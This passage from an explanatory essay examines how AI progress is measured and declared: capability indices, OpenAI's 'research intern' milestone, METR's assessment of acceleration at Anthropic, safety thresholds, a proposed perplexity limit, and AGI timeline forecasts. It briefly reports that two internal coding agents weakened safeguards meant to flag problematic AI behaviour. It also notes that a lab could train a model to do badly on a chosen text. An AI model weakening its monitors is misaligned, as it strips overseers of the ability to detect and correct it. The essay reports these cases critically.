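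Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small gain in score may represent a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If so, the data can't show whether progress is accelerating. A horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 over equal periods is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings, and the test results don't show which measure is right.

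If the ECI formula holds, a five-point gain multiplies a model's odds on ARC-AGI by about 2.9 and on WeirdML by about 1.5, wherever the model starts. The index is therefore suitable for predicting scores and for noticing when models gain points faster than before. But each point may not be equally valuable to a user, so Lewis's objection still applies to claims that capability in general has doubled or sped up.

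The index uses only models' scores, so it can't show how models compare with people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds nine human groups to the fit as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, and replaces the single scale with four. On the axis for fluid intelligence, models have probably passed average people but not experts. But the extra detail makes the fit less stable. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently, enough to shift by months or years the dates when models would overtake the top groups.

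## What systems do in use and how milestones are declared

Time horizons and index scores come from tests that researchers design. AI companies also have evidence from the real work their own staff give to AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on this work, and OpenAI used its figures to declare a milestone.

### A research intern by September 2026

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". The company defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would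 take a skilled researcher several days.

The table compares this milestone with the parts that a usable milestone needs.

| Part | What OpenAI specified |
|---|---|
| Construct | Carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction |
| Tasks | Whatever its researchers gave their agents |
| Harness and tools | Internal coding agents, which changed during the year |
| Scoring rule | An AI classifier judges whether a task succeeded |
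| Pass mark | None |
| Human baseline | None for interns, only an estimate of how long a person would need for each task |
| Attempts | No limit, and people may step in to help |
| Who checks | OpenAI |

The definition of an intern doesn't say how often the system has to succeed or how much direction a person may give it, so two readers can accept every figure OpenAI published and still disagree about whether its system qualifies. The amount of direction matters because, although human interns need some too, a supervisor who has to find the bug herself hasn't delegated much of the work.

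Most of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median member of the research organization was using over $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th-percentile user over $7,000. Agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using, but running time doesn't measure what they accomplished, since an agent may spend eight hours on a job that takes a person one. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

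OpenAI concedes that some of these figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure has the same problem, because more code does not necessarily mean better research.

A more persuasive sign is that OpenAI's researchers ask one another for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Nobody created the office hours to measure AI, so there was little reason to distort attendance. But the office hours covered only troubleshooting, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the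 agents produced.

The most direct evidence is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI gives no figure in its text for longer tasks, although its definition includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 35 tasks in 100 succeed, 35 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be between 35% and 65%.

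OpenAI named no outside judge, and Fortune (2026) noted that the post appeared under the company's byline instead of a named author's. OpenAI also published no comparison with actual interns. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, came closest to making one when he told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He knows the work well, but he was answering a question about his own employer's goal.

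By September, OpenAI seems to have had agents that could finish many well-defined research tasks of up to a day, often with help. Only OpenAI can check whether they handled multi-day tasks often enough to justify the title.

### Announcing AGI

The intern milestone has gaps, but it is far more specific than Huang's and Brockman's statements that month that AGI had arrived. A sceptic can at least ask for the intern's success rate on three-day tasks. Brockman called the release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era" and said people may eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. Neither he nor Huang gave a definition or a test, so no result could show that either was wrong.

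The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's results with proposed tests of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its table cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't account for. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence.

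Astra's available scores vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Someone could therefore argue for or against declaring AGI by choosing which score to cite. ARC Prize had cautioned that even saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

A claim also has to be about one system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them, so the proof is weak evidence for a claim about Astra.

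Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, answered Huang with a list of ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. People who dispute the choice of tasks can still check whether a system has done them.

### Success without help

On November 18 OpenAI published a second post in the same series, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so its September figures aren't directly comparable with these.

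These rates are a better guide than the September ones to what the agents can do alone. They also show how much an automated intern still depends on its supervisor. If a three-day job consists of three tasks of four to eight hours each, and the agent has an independent 35% chance of finishing each one alone, it would finish the whole job alone about 4% of the time (0.35³).

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the agents became more capable. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they switched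 to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any change in the agents.

The success rate could also understate the improvement, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents. OpenAI could separate agents' improvement from changes in task difficulty by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

The November data include two other signs of how much researchers value agents. Median daily use reached $2,400 in October, about four times the mid-August figure, though a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

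None of these figures accounts for harm. OpenAI disclosed in an incident report on October 20 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An employer would count such conduct against a human intern, even if the intern finished every task on time.

### Benchmarks against daily work

Naam used OpenAI's November data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizons they would get on METR's tests. He compared these estimates with horizons based on actual use inside OpenAI and Google, which had published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. With matching models and an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The task lengths forecast in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress,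 were 111 and 114 times the internal figures.

Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1. That is 133 times his central estimate of the internal horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratio of 33 is also based on the 12-minute horizon, the benchmark horizon for the matched model is about 6.6 hours.

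OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. METR's curve has two adjustable parameters, so two success rates are enough to determine it. The calculation below treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
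| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October, 16 minutes, is close to Naam's 12, so his internal figure looks reasonable. But the table also shows that the comparison with METR depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and the last row shows similarly slow growth from March to October. Over those seven months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The gap between METR's and OpenAI's horizons is also smaller at 50%, where METR's longest, 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

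Critics have objected that the Epoch index may not be the right measure to convert into horizons. The objection has some merit for the larger ratios. METR's tests found a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which would mean about 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% is well above that range, so the ratios of 133 and 177 probably exaggerate the gap. The ratio of 33 is based on 6.6 hours, which is within the range.

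Another objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible, such as analyzing data that nobody recorded. Test-makers try to remove such tasks, but people in an office can't. If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. That nearly threefold increase would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released figures of the same detail and quality, and he calls on it to do so. Until it does, outsiders can't test this explanation. A lead by Anthropic also wouldn't explain the ratio of 33, which compares benchmark and internal results for matching models.

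A difference in whose time serves as the human baseline could matter more than any of these. METR's times are closest to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on some problems. OpenAI's classifier estimates the time "a human" would take. If that means one of OpenAI's own researchers, a 12-minute task there might take a contractor 1 to 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to roughly two- to sevenfold. OpenAI could resolve this by having outsiders attempt a sample of the delegated tasks.

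Naam is probably right that agents do worse at daily work than on benchmarks. He attributes the gap to test-makers favouring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. METR also found that models did worse on work that needed judgement. The size of the gap is much less certain than a figure like 33 suggests.

### An outside assessment with most of the evidence redacted

METR has seen the kind of data that Naam wants Anthropic to publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal records and held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased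 models.

METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times that earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

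The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

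The earlier scores matter because the speedup is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate. If the index went from rising 10 points a year to rising 19, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13 points a year, the factor is only about 1.5.

METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On that estimate, a company whose rate of progress had doubled would have sped up only about 1.2 times without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

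In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Such a figure can be compatible with the company as a whole working only about twice as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged, a project would take 54% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.85 times.

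METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

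Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but on its own it is compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling. The case for "about twice" rather than 1.3 times depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous. Since readers can't reproduce the estimate, it is best weighed as expert testimony.

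One reason to take the testimony seriously is that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Another is that it published a finding awkward for Anthropic, that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. OpenAI published more of its data on the research intern but judged the result itself. Ideally, a milestone declaration would include as much data as OpenAI published, and an evaluator as independent as METR would judge the result.

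### Thresholds that trigger duties

AI companies' safety frameworks set milestones called capability thresholds, which are levels of a potentially dangerous ability that require extra safeguards. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then required its staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments.

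According to OpenAI's data, Astra-class models' share of computing power in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. The restrictions therefore changed which models OpenAI worked on much more than how much work it did.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

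Even with a number in the definition, people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

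In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's baseline, the same recent progress would be a smaller multiple of it.

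A framework should also specify what to do when an estimate's confidence interval straddles the threshold. A company needs the lower end to exceed the threshold before claiming an achievement, but a cautious company would act on a danger as soon as the upper end does. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could not yet claim that its progress had doubled, but under the cautious rule it would already have to apply any safeguards that a doubling requires. OpenAI followed something like this rule when it acted on preliminary evidence about Astra.

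The quality of the evidence matters as much as the rule. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found it inadequate because the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

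### A proposed limit based on perplexity

Each company sets its own thresholds, so a cautious company risks falling behind. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed that labs agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

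Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If it gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because it needs only text, so testers don't have to keep inventing harder tasks as models improve.

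Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this argument, because its score depended heavily on the adapter, which doesn't change how well the underlying model predicts text.

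Kaplan also argued that the measure would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A lab at the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more capable models without passing it.

His remaining objection was that perplexity is easy to game. Suppose one model divides text into tokens of four characters and has a perplexity of 16, while another uses tokens of two characters and has a perplexity of 4. Both use one bit of information per character, so they predict the text equally well, but the model with longer tokens would count as much weaker under a limit based on perplexity per token. Measuring bits per character would fix this, but it wouldn't stop a lab from training a model to do badly on the chosen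 text, so an outside tester would have to keep the text secret.

Even an accurate perplexity score would not show whether a model can break into a computer network or speed up AI research. Labs that adopted a perplexity limit would still need to test those abilities directly.

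## Forecasts and surveys built on milestones

If companies and governments learn about a capability threshold only when a model reaches it, they have little time to prepare. Forecasts can give earlier warning, and anyone can check them later against what happened.

### What a forecast milestone needs

To forecast a milestone, people need a date, written resolution criteria, a judge to apply them, and a link between the milestone and something they care about. For the browser milestone, the question could be whether a publicly available model will complete at least 150 of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks by the end of 2027, with one attempt at each and human review of every recorded failure. An independent evaluator could settle that. The link to what people care about is weaker, because a company that wants to delegate its web tasks cares about its own websites, not a fixed set of copies.

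The criteria also have to specify whether a milestone is reached when a system becomes feasible, when it is built, or when it is announced. A system can be feasible before anybody builds it, and a company can build one without announcing it. Forecasters may disagree about whether to allow for wars or new laws that slow development.

Finding someone to judge whether a milestone has been reached can be hard. OpenAI predicted that it would build an AI research intern by September 2026, and later decided for itself that it had. In March 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), about a Turing-test contest, as "ambiguous". A question that depends on an outside prize needs a rule for how it resolves if nobody awards the prize.

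### Crisp questions and important ones

The easiest milestones to judge are often not the ones people care about. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will transform the economy and asks when AI will be able to do 99% of today's remote jobs. The answer may depend on the last 1% needed to reach that threshold, which might include jobs the law reserves for humans. Those jobs could delay the milestone for decades without making much difference to the economy.

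A forecaster could ask directly when AI will be able to take over the world, or when it will have made half of all workers permanently unemployable. These events matter more than the milestones, but people could argue for years about whether they had happened. For example, it is hard to tell whether an unemployed person is permanently unemployable.

In early 2026, Cotra tried to find a middle course in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone is a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep running and reproducing if every human suddenly died. She thinks it could exist within five years and probably will within ten. The milestone bears directly on her main concern, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. The definition also reveals disagreements, since many people who say AGI has arrived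 would find her dates absurd.

But the milestone is still hard to judge, because nobody will remove all the humans to test it, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do jobs that may or may not be essential. A more practical approach is to forecast a clearly defined milestone, then separately estimate the chance that the important outcome follows. If the milestone has a 60% chance of happening by 2028, and the outcome has a 50% chance of following within two years of it, the chance of both is 30%. People who disagree about the forecast can then see which of the two estimates they disagree about.

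### Surveys of researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to.

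Each respondent answered questions about four tasks, so every task received about 250 estimates. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. By the averaged curves, all but six tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

The survey also asked about human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labour" meant that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. The people asked about occupations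 had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The format of the question also changed the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a milestone to reach fixed probabilities, while the others gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. A single published median can therefore hide a twofold difference caused by question format.

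These answers are now three years old. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). But the 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published results.

### An expert panel

Surveying the same panel repeatedly can show how its members change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of one such panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

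The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050. The institute summarized the result as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

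A panel vote settles who decides, but forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions. In 2025, panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different, because someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

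Questions about METR's time horizon avoid this difficulty because METR publishes the figure. The median expert expected a system to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037.

### A crowd question with four conditions

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is one of the best-known questions on Metaculus. To qualify, a system must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner silver medal, do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

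In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that the Atari game was the only condition left to meet, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires one unified system to meet every condition, so successes by separate models don't count as partial completion.

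The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, which a developer that trained on much of the internet could hardly guarantee. An ordinary chatbot would also fail the Turing test because it says that it is an AI. GPT-4.5 needed a persona to pass, so somebody would have to build and test a suitable system on purpose. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) says the Turing test seems the hardest condition because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail.

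The crowd's median forecast shows the effect of these obstacles. It once stood at October 18, 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction-market question. It later moved to October 2027 and then June 2028, before returning to September 3, 2027, by about the middle of 2026. That last forecast came from about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, with the middle half of the probability falling between September 2026 and November 2029. The expected date moved about two years later even though models improved greatly over the period. A change in this median may therefore reflect doubts about meeting the question's formal requirements as much as beliefs about AI.

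### A bet on ten tasks

In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage made a public bet on the ten tasks that Marcus later cited in reply to Nvidia's head. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two others, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases, require professional skill. The remaining four, which include making Nobel-calibre discoveries, are at the limit of human ability.

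Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, with the money going to charity. At those odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. (Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the odds are a weaker signal than they would be in an ordinary bet. Marcus also warned readers not to infer his own beliefs from them.)

The bet handles several problems better than most. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI doesn't fail a task because nobody saw a market for it. Ten completely separate systems would not count. An agreed panel of judges can take months and consult anyone, which they will need to do because "Pulitzer-caliber" has no defined threshold. By contrast, the Kurzweil–Kapor bet specifies how many hours its interviews last.

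Marcus and Brundage also clarified some criteria after publication. For the task of converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, a system must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers. A system that converts each paper correctly 97% of the time would pass only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

The choice of "at least eight" instead of "all ten" matters a great deal. Suppose each task has a 90% chance of being done by the deadline, and the tasks are independent. The chance of exactly k successes is:

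P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10 − k)

This gives a 34.9% chance of ten successes, 38.7% of nine and 19.4% of eight, which add up to a 93% chance of at least eight.

Real tasks are not independent, because better reasoning or memory would help with many of them at once. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each task has a 98% chance of being achieved if progress is fast and an 82% chance if it is slow. Each task's overall chance is still 90%.

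| | At least eight | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 93% | 35% |
| Fast or slow progress, equally likely | 87% | 48% |
| Tasks that all succeed or fail together | 90% | 90% |

Correlation makes success on all ten tasks more likely, because successes tend to come together. Multiplying ten separate probabilities will therefore usually underestimate that chance. Correlation has a smaller effect on the chance of at least eight successes, and here it lowers that chance, because failures also come together. If one task is much harder than the others, a forecast of "all ten" is mainly a forecast about that task. The Metaculus question has this weakness because it allows no failures among its four conditions.

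### Forecasting each component

A forecaster can also estimate how long each missing ability will take. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) did this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* for the ten domains on which GPT-5 had scored 57%. They sorted the gaps by the kind of advance each would need: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift that reshapes the field.

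They thought ordinary engineering would probably close nearly all the gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. At that pace, a model would match the human average of 88.9% about ten months after GPT-5. Only long-term memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

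This method lets critics challenge a single component, but it is least informative about the most important one, memory storage. Both models had scored zero on it, so there was no trend to extend, and the overall date depends on a judgement about when someone will think of a solution. The threshold also requires nearly full marks on all ten components. A system that earned only half of the ten points for memory storage could not exceed 95% even if the rest were perfect.

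### Extending a trend

Trend models replace some of this judgement with arithmetic. METR's latest figures make a simple example. Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A full-time work month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve). The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 / 27) = 2.63

At 3.6 months each, these take 9.5 months, so the horizon would reach a work month in early September 2027 if the trend holds. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

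| Assumption | Months until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 5.1 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 13.8 |
| Doubling slows to every 7 months | 18.4 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, with a horizon now five times shorter | 17.8 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler, who calculated how far horizons would move if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ. An error that large would change the date by only four months, because horizons are growing so fast. A slower trend or a stricter success rate would change it more. The calculation also assumes that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume.

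The forecast may also be impossible to resolve. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice as many as METR's original study took. A system that succeeded on half of well-specified month-long software tasks could not necessarily replace an employee for a month.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts a milestone closer to this economic question. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer which it would choose.

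The group first tied this milestone to METR's time horizon, but its members couldn't agree on which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

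months = doubling time × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here U_now is the present uplift and U_AC is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The ratio is 19, so the milestone is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, away. If the required uplift is 32, as in the group's full model, the wait is 25 months. If instead the present uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible value, the wait is 44 months. The forecast therefore depends more on the present uplift than on the required uplift.

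It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up programming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its randomized trials of programmers have become unreliable because some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. Kokotajlo's doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Anthropic's staff later estimated a factor of 12 for their own work. If that were the true coding uplift, the same formula would put an Automated Coder four months away.

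All three of the group's methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously favoured their existing views. It also found that some members had allowed for political slowdowns and others had not. Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates should be earlier than those in forecasts of what will actually happen.

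The main forecasts cover events that differ too much to average.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Khoja, 2025 | A released model scores above 95% on ten domains | End of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
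| Metaculus, 2026 | One system meets four test conditions | September 2027 |

### How accurate the forecasts have been

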